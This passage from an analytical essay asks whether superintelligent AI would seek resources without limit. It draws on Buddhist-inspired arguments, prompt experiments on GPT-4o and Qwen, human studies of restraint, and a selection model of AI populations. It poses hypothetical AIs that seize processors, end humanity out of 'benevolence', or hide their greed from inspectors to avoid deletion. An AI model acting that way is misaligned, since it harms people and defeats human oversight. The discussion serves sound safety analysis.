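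- Human infants and many animals are *non-reflective*. They can't distinguish how things seem from how they are.
- A *pre-reflective* mind can make that distinction. It tests hypotheses and knows it may be wrong. It also has a story about its past, plans for its future and a fear of extinction.
- A *reflective* mind has gone on to Descartes's thought that everything might be an illusion except its own thinking. It now sees itself as a self-sufficient subject, and worries about questions such as whether it would survive being uploaded to a computer.
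- A *post-reflective* mind has struggled with these questions and got past them. It can still tell itself from others for practical purposes, but it sees no deep boundary there, so its personal survival no longer seems important.

Shanahan thinks humans rarely if ever reach the last condition, because evolution built concern for the individual organism into our brains. Software might reach it more easily. He imagines a society of AIs that regularly split and merge, and remain separate only long enough to complete a train of thought. They could still wonder whether everything was an illusion, but they would conclude "there is thought" rather than "I think".

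Shanahan sees no reason to expect a post-reflective AI to want to reproduce or modify itself. Runaway growth in intelligence, which some people predict, might stop if every superior AI were like this. In a footnote, he adds that such beings might not want to colonise other worlds either.

He also argues that minds have no other path to follow. He suggests that sophisticated thinking may require a vast number of parallel processes that combine into a whole with a single purpose, and that such a whole can naturally be said to suffer. A being that can both suffer and reflect can hope to be free from suffering altogether, and if it understands the post-reflective condition, it will try to reach it.

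Each step is a conjecture, and Shanahan says he isn't making empirical predictions. He allows that powerful and destructive AIs could remain pre-reflective or reflective forever, and that an AI could become far more intelligent before becoming post-reflective. His "superior" AI also differs from a superintelligence in the usual sense. He excludes any improvement that comes only from speed, size or numbers, and he would count a merely human-level AI as superior if it became post-reflective. So his argument leaves open whether an AI that greatly outperforms us in practically every field would still be greedy for resources.

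A larger problem is that an agent can lose its sense of self and keep its goals. Bostrom, quoted in *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016), suggests that AIs that swap memories and copy themselves might be more like a "functional soup" than a society of individuals, and that their goals would be what persists through the changes. The coffee robot would still avoid trucks without any idea of itself as a lasting subject. Indifference to survival might make expansion easier, since such an AI could send copies on journeys that a self-concerned mind would refuse.

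In an interview with Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Murray Shanahan on AI Consciousness*, Shanahan called the paper very speculative and "slightly bonkers". He said he had been thinking about the Buddha and wondering whether we could build something less hampered by its ego than we are. The paper makes that possibility vivid, but it does much less to support the idea that intelligence alone leads to it.

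### Working out what a goal means

The philosopher Petersen makes an argument that doesn't depend on meditation or enlightenment, starting from Bostrom's view that nobody can program a complex goal directly. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples or clips 20 nanometres long count, and whether something is still a paperclip if no paper is left to clip. An AI with such a goal would have to learn what the goal really is.

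Learning needs a standard of correctness, which creates a dilemma. If the AI corrects its final goal by some further standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal, but without any standard the change is arbitrary. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The AI looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its beliefs, its other aims and the available means, much as people do when they work out what they really want.

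He then argues that coherence extends over time, using an example from the philosophers Derek Parfit and Sharon Street. A woman named Hortense never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so she books painful surgery for Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when Tuesday arrives, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. An agent has to cooperate with its later selves to avoid this kind of conflict. Software that can duplicate itself has no sharp line between a later self and a descendant, so the AI has to treat the goals of both much like its own.

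Finally, Petersen applies this backwards, to the AI's designers. The AI is their successor, so what they wanted helps determine its goal. Their goals are in turn connected to other people's, and he thinks ethical reasoning is plausibly just the search for coherence among everyone's goals.

If this works, the AI would conclude that its goal was to make *useful* paperclips, and the world needs only so many of those. A goal that looked insatiable would become roughly satiable because the AI understood its task better, and the AI wouldn't need to value moderation.

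The backward step is the weakest. An AI could understand why its designers wanted paperclips and still not adopt their reasons. Similarly, understanding that evolution shaped our desires in ways that led to reproduction doesn't commit us to having as many children as possible. Petersen gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to program in full. If someone could specify a paperclip exactly by its alloy, shape and size, the AI might never need to work out what paperclips are for.

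### Wise and still alarming

A wise AI might also reach conclusions that we would find appalling. In a 2017 essay on "benevolent artificial anti-natalism", the philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that reasons about ethics better than we do and sincerely wants to reduce suffering. It notices that humans have an *existence bias*, a craving to go on existing that distorts their judgement of whether existence is good for them. The AI, which doesn't share this bias, reasons that nobody can suffer from not existing and concludes that it would be kindest if no conscious beings like us existed in future. Metzinger presents this as a thought experiment and does not predict or recommend it.

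The imagined AI is free of the craving for existence that the Buddha warned about, though a Buddhist might wonder whether it has the craving for non-existence, which he also warned about. Even without craving, it would need enormous influence to end humanity, however gently, so it could still try to control a great deal.

In 2025, posts on online forums used the name *superwisdom* for the more hopeful view that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be far wiser, and therefore wouldn't want to dominate us. This conflates two meanings of "wisdom". One is a competence, which a superintelligence would have by definition but could put to almost any use. The other includes caring about the right things. An AI that was wise in this second sense might well be restrained, but someone still has to show that intelligence brings that kind of wisdom. Metzinger's example suggests a further difficulty,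 since his AI has both kinds, at least as he tells the story.

### Prompting a model to be wise

Some people who take contemplative wisdom seriously don't expect AI to develop it on its own. In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) warn of a phase in which AI surpasses humans in many fields but lacks the maturity to use its abilities well. They want developers to build four Buddhist principles into AI: mindfulness, the continuous awareness of one's own mental processes; emptiness, the recognition that beliefs and goals are provisional; non-duality, which loosens the boundary between self and others; and boundless care for all beings.

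The researchers first tested GPT-4o on 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of potentially harmful requests. The model answered each prompt once without added instructions and once with each of six sets of instructions. GPT-4o also graded the answers from 0 to 100.

| Added instructions | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.4 |
| Emptiness | 64.7 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 |
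| Non-duality | 71.3 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 |
| All four principles | 74.7 |

"Prior relaxation" is a more structured version of emptiness. Before answering, the model writes down its possible biases, the harms that might result and the limits of its knowledge. The combined prompt improved the average by 15.3 points, or nearly one standard deviation. Every improvement was statistically significant except the one from emptiness.

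It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Buddhism. The baseline was the bare request, not an equally long prompt that simply told the model to think carefully about harm. Prior relaxation comes closest to such a prompt, although it includes a line about emptiness, and it achieved 9.4 of the 15.3 points.

The grading also favoured the contemplative prompts. Depth of wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40% of the marking scheme, and the combined prompt asks for compassion almost explicitly. One request was for help with cheating in a test. Without added instructions, GPT-4o refused. With the boundless-care instructions, it expressed sympathy, suggested talking to the teacher and offered help with studying. The longer answer is kinder and probably more useful, but both answers avoid helping with the cheating.

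These results are even weaker evidence about greed. The emptiness principle is the most relevant to relentless acquisition, because it includes an instruction to hold objectives lightly, but it had the smallest effect. The model also had nothing to acquire in the benchmark, where its task was to answer requests.

A later version of the paper, retitled *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence*, adds a closer test, the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Contemplative Agent Rules*, the developer shimo4228 describes the paper's version as ten rounds against opponents that never cooperate, cooperate half the time or always cooperate, and reports that the contemplative prompts raised cooperation by more than seven standard deviations.

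An effect of seven standard deviations means that the two groups hardly overlap, but the change in behaviour could still be moderate. The effect size is the change divided by the variation within each group, and a language model that makes nearly the same choices in every game has very little variation.

The game does measure a sort of generosity. The opponents follow fixed probabilities, so the model can't make them more cooperative by cooperating itself. Under a common scoring system, a model facing an opponent that always cooperates gets 3 points a round for cooperating and 5 for defecting, but defecting lowers the joint total from 6 to 5. A model that cooperates therefore gives up some of its own points to increase the total.

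Shimo4228 has also run small, informal versions of the experiment, and the results suggest that the effect depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Against six opponents, the model Qwen 3.5 9B cooperated 62.5% of the time with no added prompt, 91.7% with a prompt modelled closely on the paper's, and 68.3% with Shimo4228's own wording of the same four principles.

The effect also differs between models. In *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, the same developer, writing as Shimo, found that the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds with an opponent that always defected, and lost 96 to 1. GPT-4o-mini cooperated with that opponent in only a quarter of the rounds. Shimo suspects that smarter models resist such prompts more, but ran each model only once, which is far too few runs to establish a trend.

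Even a large and reliable effect would be weak evidence of what a model wants. Language models follow instructions, and prompts that describe a selfish or competitive character can make them cooperate less in the same kind of game. Behaviour that changes whenever someone rewrites the prompt fails Armstrong's test for having a goal. Laukkonen and colleagues call their experiment a pilot and hope to move from prompts to training. It would be more informative to train a model on these principles, give it a task that extra computing power would help with, and see whether it leaves that power unused when the prompt doesn't mention wisdom.

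### From sages to superintelligence

The human evidence has a selection problem too. We know about sages because their followers thought their lives worth recording, and those followers usually believed already that wise people live simply. A shrewd and learned person who made a fortune was more likely to be remembered as a merchant or a statesman. So a list of famous sages would contain few rich people even if wisdom had no effect on how much people want.

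Shanahan admits that there is little reliable evidence of people who have become post-reflective. He mentions one possible case, Thích Quảng Đức, the Buddhist monk who burned himself to death in South Vietnam to protest religious oppression. The monk's composure suggests that he didn't much care about his own survival, although Shanahan points out that a martyr who expects to be reborn may still believe in a lasting self. The case also shows how determined a selfless person can be, since the monk pursued his purpose even though it meant dying.

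Many sages could also live on little because other people did the work. Buddhist monks depended on alms from householders like Sigala, who were supposed to put half their wealth back into their businesses. Aristotle counted slaves as part of a household's property. Epicurus asked a friend for a small pot of cheese so that he could have a feast when he liked, but he owned slaves, some of whom he freed in his will. These sages may have wanted little for themselves, but to know how much their way of life used, we would have to count the farms and labour that supported it. For a contented AI, we would likewise have to count the data centre it runs in, even if somebody else owns it.

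More fundamentally, the traditions are strongest on craving, which is only one possible cause of greed. A monk who has overcome craving still needs food, robes, shelter and medicine. Even if insight left the laboratory AI entirely unattached to its processors, it could still rent every one it could find, because people are dying of malaria and more processors would help it develop the vaccine sooner.

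Laukkonen and colleagues would reply that an AI that understood how everything depends on everything else would see other beings' welfare as part of its own. That may be true of agents that need each other. But a superintelligence without rivals might depend on humans very little. If it knew this, it would have no selfish reason to look after them, and would do so only if it cared about them for their own sake.

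Yet a mind that wants nothing for itself can still need a lot of resources to care for others. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022), Thomas Doctor and colleagues propose that intelligence grows with care, by which they mean concern with relieving stress and suffering. They compare agents by how far their concerns reach in space and time. A simple organism is concerned with its immediate surroundings, while a person can worry about what happens on another continent after their death. The bodhisattva, who in Buddhist tradition vows to free all beings from suffering, has the widest concern. Śāntideva, an eighth-century monk who wanted nothing for himself, hoped to remain for as long as space and living beings endure, to relieve the misery of the world.

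Suppose that helping each being is a satiable goal, with the same flattening curve as before. If an AI divides r units of resources equally among N beings, the total value is

V(r) = N(1 − e^(−r/N))

The AI needs about 6.9 units to get 99.9% of the possible value for one being, and about 55 billion units to do the same for eight billion people. The goal is still satiable, but the amount that satisfies it grows in proportion to the number of beings the AI cares about. Including animals would raise that number enormously. If the AI also wanted to create new beings with good lives, the number might have no limit.

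Compassion would at least keep such an AI from taking what others need, but it would not obviously stop it from taking stars that nobody is using. To leave those alone, the AI would need a reason not to use them even when it could do good with them. The *Daodejing* offers one. Chapter 29 calls the world a sacred vessel, and says that those who try to take hold of it and improve it will ruin it. An AI that believed this would probably leave the stars alone. But this is a claim about the effects of intervening, and a superintelligence could check it case by case. It might find that some interventions, such as handing out mosquito nets, do good even if Laozi was right about emperors.

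## How have human morals and institutions restrained the pursuit of resources?

Few people live like sages, but most take much less than they could. Some don't want more. Others do, but their neighbours, customs or laws restrain them. The difference matters because an AI might share human wants but not human constraints, or the reverse.

### How much money do people want?

Economics textbooks often assume that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* by asking 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money they would have in it. Participants chose from imaginary lottery prizes that rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. Every prize had the same odds, so anyone who wanted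 as much as possible should have chosen the largest.

Fewer than a quarter did. In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough. The share who wanted as much as they could get ranged from 8% to 39% and was highest in Indonesia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Most people don’t actually want to be millionaires* (2022). These people tended to be younger, live in cities, and value power, success and independence. But some said they would spend part of the money on the common good, so they may have wanted it for a large project rather than for its own sake.

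The survey is better evidence that people's wants have a limit than that they are modest. If eight billion people each had $10 million, their total wealth would be about $80,000 trillion, roughly 700 times the world's annual economic output.

The answers were also hypothetical, and people who actually had $10 million might start to want more. The economist Richard Easterlin had argued something similar from American surveys between 1975 and 1991, which asked people which of ten goods, including a second car and a holiday home, they had and which they wanted. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they went on wanting about two more of these goods than they had. Bain and Bongiorno reanalysed the full data on 11,865 people in *Are people’s economic wants insatiable?*. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, his account of the work, Bain reports that people with higher incomes had fewer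 unfulfilled wants, and that a substantial share had none. Ten goods are too few to settle the matter, since someone who owns all ten may want something that isn't on the list, such as a yacht. But the surveys also asked directly about wealth, and only about half the respondents wanted a lot of money.

If wants have limits, growing prosperity might make people less greedy. *Increased affluence explains the emergence of ascetic wisdoms and moralizing religions* (Baumard, Hyafil and colleagues, 2015) examines traditions stressing self-discipline that appeared in the eastern Mediterranean, the Ganges Valley and China between about 500 and 300 BCE. It measures prosperity by estimating how much energy people in each region captured, and finds an exceptional rise just before these traditions appeared. Prosperity accounted for the timing, while population size and political complexity did not. The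 paper suggests that affluence turned people away from grabbing resources and towards self-control and cooperation.

The historical scientist Peter Turchin likes the method but doubts the result. The study compares eight regions and counts three as having had the change. In *Does Affluence Lead to Asceticism?*, Turchin objects that this leaves out Zoroastrianism and Egypt, and that the energy estimates for the period are much shakier than the study implies. With so few regions, reclassifying one or two could change the answer. Religion may also have caused affluence rather than resulted from it. The biologist Bernard Crespi suggests in Scientific American's *Did Affluence Spur the Rise of Modern Religions?* that religion made people richer by helping them cooperate.

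Bain and Bongiorno's survey gives a further reason for doubt, because a country's level of economic development didn't predict whether its people had limited wants. Perhaps nearly all modern countries are already past whatever threshold mattered in antiquity. Still, little here suggests that an agent would become moderate just by becoming rich.

### How foragers deal with a bully

A group in which most people are easily satisfied can still have one very ambitious member. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that members of small hunter-gatherer societies deliberately keep one another equal. Other anthropologists had mostly attributed this equality to environment or social structure. In a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, the other members join forces to dominate anyone who tries to lead them too forcefully, whereas in most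 ape groups a few individuals dominate the rest.

Human morals and institutions usually restrain people gently at first. Immortalista's *How Hunter-Gatherers Maintained Their Egalitarian Ways* (2022) describes how a band teases someone who boasts or fails to share, and acts as if he doesn't exist if teasing doesn't work. One forager explained that his people call a proud hunter's meat worthless to "cool his heart and make him gentle".

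Boehm thinks foragers do want to dominate others. Course notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville summarise his view as a maxim: dominate if you can, but above all avoid being dominated. Each forager gives up a small chance of ruling the others in return for near certainty that nobody will rule him.

This bargain seems to depend on the size of the group. *The Inverted Pyramid* (Junk, 2011) quotes Boehm as expecting equality wherever people live in small, locally independent groups. Chiefdoms, kingdoms and states have marked hierarchies again, although their people are the same species with much the same desires. A chief who has guards and stored food has much less to fear from teasing.

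### What punishment adds

Field reports make it hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from the threat of punishment and how much from goodwill. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, separated the two in a laboratory experiment with 112 students.

The students played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. A contributor therefore lost 0.6 tokens on each token he put in, while the group gained 0.6. If everyone contributed everything, they each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one member kept his 20 while the others contributed theirs, he ended with 44 and they had 24 each.

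In half the rounds, members could then see what each of the others had contributed and pay to punish them. One punishment point cost the punisher one token and removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. More points cost progressively more, up to 30 tokens for ten points. In the example, one point from each of the three contributors would reduce the free rider's 44 tokens to 30.8, slightly less than he would have earned by contributing.

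A purely selfish player would never pay to punish in the last round, because they would gain nothing from it. Knowing this, selfish players would ignore the threat of punishment and contribute nothing. In some sessions, the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round so that no one could punish in the hope of future benefits. Students still punished, and they punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the average of the others.

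| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reshuffled groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Reshuffled groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Stable groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Stable groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among students in stable groups, 82.5% contributed everything they had in the final round with punishment, while 53% contributed nothing in the final round without it.

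Contributions rose as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they removed it, though the students were no more or less moral in one condition than in the other. Goodwill didn't last ten rounds without the threat of punishment, but it still mattered because somebody had to be willing to pay to punish others.

*Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the decline to imperfect conditional cooperation. Many people will contribute if others do, but they prefer to contribute slightly less. When everyone tries to stay slightly below the average, the average falls, so the decline doesn't require many selfish people.

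Punishment was unusually easy in the laboratory because everyone saw exactly what the others had done, nobody could leave or join during a round, and no one was too powerful to punish.

### Sharing a ditch

Real communities have to create such conditions for themselves. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they do it with common-pool resources, such as forests, fisheries and irrigation water, which many people can use and each user depletes. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described long-lasting systems that the users ran themselves, although scholars had often assumed that only a government or a private owner could prevent users from ruining such resources. She proposed eight design principles that these systems seemed to share.

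Farmers in the Taos Valley of New Mexico, for example, share irrigation ditches called acequias, as described in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010). When water is plentiful, each farmer receives water, and owes work or other contributions to the system, in proportion to the land he owns. When water is scarce, the rule changes so that everyone gets enough to survive. The farmers irrigate one stretch of land before moving to the next, so neighbours can easily see who is taking water and nobody has to patrol the ditch. Communities can take their disputes with each other to court, and some court agreements more than a century old are still the basis for sharing water.

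These arrangements make taking too much water easy to notice and give each farmer a reason to expect the others to keep to the rules, without requiring anyone to want less water.

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies of Ostrom's principles, which gave them 77 separate cases to compare. They split three of the principles into two conditions each, then recorded whether each condition was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully. Many case studies didn't mention every condition, so the total number of cases differs for each condition.

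| Condition | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules for taking fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Users' benefits match their contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
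| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties increase with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Governments let users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Large systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

Each condition was associated with success more often than not, and the association was statistically significant at the usual 5% level for all but the last. Having monitors helped, but the most striking result was that communities whose monitors were users, or were accountable to users, succeeded in 27 of 28 cases.

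These are associations in published case studies, and the reviewers relied on the original researchers' judgments of what counted as success. Causation can also run in the opposite direction. In a study of 95 Indian forests, those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once their forest was already in trouble. The overall pattern is still hard to dismiss, since it holds for fisheries, forests and irrigation.

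The arrangements also depend on excluding outsiders. In the 1990s, people from outside the traditional fishing communities began to compete for the catch at Chilika Lake in India. These newcomers had little reason to follow rules that had worked among neighbours. The conflict turned violent in 1999, and four community members were shot.

### When a state gave up a profitable trade

States have fewer neighbours and no effective authority above them, so costly restraint by a state is especially interesting. The largest example Kaufmann and Pape could find is Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade from 1807 to 1867 (*Explaining Costly International Moral Action*).

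Britain had a great deal to lose by ending the slave trade and slavery. Its ships carried 52% of the enslaved people transported across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar, largely with slave labour. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807 and abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833. Other countries didn't follow as quickly as Britain had hoped, and slave traders sailed under other flags. By 1850, Britain's share of world sugar production had fallen to 15%.

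Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain lost about 5,000 lives in total, and 1.78% of its national income a year for sixty years. Naval patrols, diplomacy and legal work made up only 0.05 percentage points of that 1.78%, and most of the rest was income Britain gave up through lost trade. By comparison, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their income in untied development aid between 1975 and 1996.

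*The British War on Slavery* (2025), by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, uses archival records to study the Royal Navy's patrols against the slave trade. According to Marginal Revolution, a blog by economists, the patrols used over 14% of the fleet at their peak. They freed some 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The large drop came after Brazil, under British pressure, enforced a ban in 1850. When members of Parliament voted on whether to end the patrols, their moral and political convictions explained their votes better than anything else.

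Blackburn disputes the moral explanation in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, arguing that reformers in Britain's ruling class came to see abolition as a fitting goal of imperial policy, and that by 1807 the government didn't want to let the Americans claim the moral credit. This helps explain the timing, but it accounts less convincingly for sixty years of losses, especially since Kaufmann and Pape find no noticeable gain in wealth or power to offset them.

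Even so, Kaufmann and Pape don't think concern for foreigners was enough on its own. The abolitionists were mostly religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who wanted to root out corruption in their own society and saw the slave trade as part of it. They also held the balance of power in Parliament at important moments, so larger factions had to bargain with them. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that states rarely take costly moral action because few societies would make such sacrifices purely to help outsiders.

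### Conquest, extinction and empty seas

Britain patrolled for slave ships, but it also fought the Opium Wars against China and went on expanding its empire. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson explains such combinations by arguing that early humans developed norms mainly to suppress violent competition within their groups. These norms required sharing and forbade hitting, threatening and boasting. In his account, competition continued where the norms didn't apply. Foragers plotted with allies while pretending to serve the whole group, and in farming societies war became the main force behind cultural change. Religions and norms then adapted to support war.

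Hanson's account is a broad sketch of history that doesn't measure the forces it compares, but it fits much of the record. Between about 1880 and 1914, European states took control of nearly all of Africa, leaving only Ethiopia and Liberia independent. *Imperial Measurement*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, argues that imperialism was extremely lucrative for some people but that it is not at all clear whether Britain gained overall. A state can therefore behave greedily because a few of its members profit, even if most get nothing.

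Norms have also allowed people to take a great deal from others in their own societies. According to a review in Revolutionary History, the writer Adam Hochschild estimates that well over three-quarters of people alive at the end of the eighteenth century were in some form of bondage, including serfdom.

Animals have fared worse. European sailors first described Steller's sea cow, a slow and very large relative of the manatee, in 1741, and hunters had apparently killed the last one by 1768. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but the last known bird died in a Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Hunters could wipe out a species without any of them wanting to, as long as each preferred killing the next animal to leaving it for someone else.

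Even a well-organised state can fail to limit its use of a resource. In 1977, Canada extended its control over fishing to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which kept most foreign fleets away from the cod off Newfoundland. It had scientists to estimate the stock and legal power to limit the catch. But the estimates were too high, and officials were slow to make cuts that would put people out of work. The stock collapsed, and in 1992 the government closed the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their jobs as a result.

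We can't tell from these examples how often restraint succeeds, because triumphs and disasters attract more attention than ordinary cases. But the examples suggest that people hold back most reliably when those they would take from can see what they are doing, retaliate and refuse to cooperate in future. Sea cows could do none of these things, and conquered peoples often couldn't do enough of them. The campaign against the slave trade is the main exception, because enslaved Africans had no way to punish Britain for ignoring them.

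### Which restraints would a superintelligence share?

Much human contentment comes from having a body. A person can eat only so many meals and sleep in one bed at a time, which is partly why $10 million sounds like plenty. An AI has no such built-in limits. Its goal might be satiable, but that would depend on its training, and we can learn little about it from human appetites. Even among humans, a large minority in the survey had no limit.

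Death is one of the few limits on gathering resources that even the most powerful people have never escaped. A 60-year-old has no reason to make an investment that takes a century to pay off, except to benefit heirs. Death also breaks up what the most successful have gathered, as when Alexander the Great's generals divided his empire. A superintelligence that could copy itself and repair its hardware might never face either limit. But mortality can also encourage greed. Some people grab what they can because they have so little time, while an AI that expected to exist for millions of years could wait.

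Rough equality of power is the restraint a lone superintelligence would most clearly lack. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. Boehm's foragers rely on something similar. A superintelligence that nobody could challenge would be like the chief with guards, but much more secure. Several AIs of similar strength might restrain each other as foragers do, but they might also compete as states do.

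Punishment soon stops working without rough equality. In Fehr and Gächter's game, three points were enough to make free riding unprofitable, because each took away a tenth of the free rider's earnings. If he were so well protected that each point took away only a hundredth, the others would need 28 points to make free riding unprofitable by bringing his 44 tokens below 32. Even if they shared these points as evenly as possible, they would cost 80 tokens, and the others have only 72 between them.

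Where punishment doesn't take too much from the punisher, it could work on an AI as well as on a person. An AI could want to avoid losing processors it needs even if it felt no shame. But an AI might be poor at punishing others. The students paid to punish free riders even when they had nothing to gain, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger. An AI that only calculated future benefits would leave many offences unpunished, unless its makers gave it some equivalent of anger or it could commit itself in advance to punishing.

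Monitoring would be harder still. The acequia farmers can see at a glance whether a neighbour is taking too much water, but humans might not recognise what a superintelligence was taking, or understand why it mattered, until much later.

That leaves inherited norms, which are the best reason to think an AI might show restraint without being forced to. Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and people often praise generosity and condemn greed. To predict how a village will treat a landlord who hoards grain in a famine, a model has to learn something about what people think of hoarding. Developers can then train it to behave like the decent characters in its data rather than the greedy ones. Omohundro's chess robot had no such background, so arguments about what it would do may not apply to a system trained on thousands of years of moral writing. Amodei's claim that models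 pick up a range of personas from human writing partly supports this view.

However, a model trained on human writing would learn from conquerors' memoirs and business advice as well as sermons, and people often write down better norms than they follow. If Hanson is right that people have long used good behaviour as a cover for competition, a model could learn to do the same. It would also learn how much norms depend on circumstances. The students who contributed generously under the threat of punishment soon lost most of their generosity when the threat was removed, even though their upbringing was the same. An AI that had learned to behave as people do might stop holding back in the same circumstances as people.

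The abolitionists show that some people keep to a principle at great loss to themselves, even when nobody can punish them for giving it up. Developers would have to reproduce that kind of commitment in an AI, though it is much rarer in history than ordinary decency among neighbours, and extend it to beings far weaker than the AI. People have worked out detailed norms for dealing with each other, but much less detailed ones for animals that can neither trade with them nor hurt them. Humans might likewise be unable to trade with a superintelligence or hurt it.

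## Would natural selection among AI systems favour greed?

An AI that has learned decent norms restrains only itself. If there are many AIs and the less scrupulous ones spread faster, restraint could become rare even if no AI changes its values and no developer wants this to happen. Biologists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens among animals and microbes, but people disagree about how far their findings apply to AIs, which humans design, test and sell.

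### How a small advantage adds up

Natural selection needs three conditions, which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Members of a population must differ, later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from, and some variants must leave more successors than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so languages, products and computer programs can meet them too.

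Suppose that two types of AI run on rented processors. The greedy type spends all its spare income on running more copies of itself, while the modest type spends only some of it that way. Greedy AIs make up 1% of the population and grow in number by 3% per period, against 2% for the modest ones. After t periods, the ratio of greedy to modest AIs is

(1/99) × (1.03/1.02)^t

The ratio reaches 1, meaning half the population is greedy, after about 471 periods. After another 471, the greedy share is 99%. The first 471 periods take about 39 years if a period is a month, and less than 20 days if it is an hour.

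By the halfway point, the modest AIs have also multiplied to about 11,000 times their starting number. They risk dying out only once no free processors are left, because from then on one type can grow only by displacing the other.

A penalty that cuts greedy AIs' growth by more than one percentage point reverses the result, and their share of the population shrinks. With a penalty of 1.5 points, it falls from 1% to about 0.1% over the same 471 periods. Inspectors could also delete greedy AIs, and deleting one in a hundred each period is just enough to shrink their share, since 1.03 × 0.99 is slightly less than 1.02. But this favours greedy AIs that hide their greed. A variant that escapes half of these deletions still grows by nearly 2.5% per period, and goes from 1% of the population to half in about 969 periods.

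Natural selection acts on what AIs do, whatever their reasons. Where more processors let an AI make more copies of itself, selection favours AIs with goals that can never be fully satisfied. An AI that craves processors spreads no faster than one that needs them to develop a vaccine, until the vaccine is ready. After that, the second AI no longer needs more processors, and the first spreads faster because it keeps acquiring them.

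### Hawks, doves and owners

In the example above, an agent benefits equally from greed however many others are greedy. That is seldom true when agents fight over something. Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a trait's success depends on how common it is. The standard example is the hawk–dove game, which grew out of work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973.

Two animals meet over some food worth 4 points, where points stand for surviving offspring. A hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which loses it 10 points. A dove makes a show of strength but runs away if the other attacks. On average, the animals get the following:

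| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Two hawks are equally likely to gain 4 or lose 10, and two doves end up with half the food each.

If 10% of the animals are hawks, a hawk averages 3.3 points per meeting and a dove 1.8, so hawks become more common. If 70% are hawks, a hawk loses 0.9 points on average and a dove gains 0.6, so hawks become rarer. The two do equally well when hawks are 40% of the population, a share equal to the value of the food divided by the loss from an injury. Selection therefore maintains a mix of hawks and doves in which both average 1.2 points, less than the 2 they would average if all were doves.

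The risk of injury limits the number of hawks. If an injury loses only 3 points, two hawks average 0.5 each, which is better than the zero a dove gets against a hawk. Hawks then do better than doves however common they are, and they take over completely. This could matter for AIs, because an animal that loses a fight may die, whereas an AI that loses a fight over a data centre might restore itself from a backup and lose a few hours' work. But a fight that wrecks the data centre leaves less for the winner.

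Restraint can also win without kindness. Suppose animals fight for food they found first and give way otherwise. If they all do this, and each is first half the time, they average 2 points and none gets hurt. With the original injury of 10 points, a hawk among them would average only 0.5 points and a dove 1, so neither can spread. Respect for property can therefore persist if both animals can tell who was there first and losing a fight hurts enough.

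### Fast eaters and thrifty ones

Microbes reproduce quickly enough for researchers to watch selection happen, and many have a trade-off between using food quickly and using it efficiently. The bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* normally turns glucose into lactate, which yields two units of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, per molecule of glucose. According to *Double emulsions as a high-throughput enrichment and isolation platform for slower-growing microbes*, a mutant without one of the enzymes gets three units but grows more slowly.

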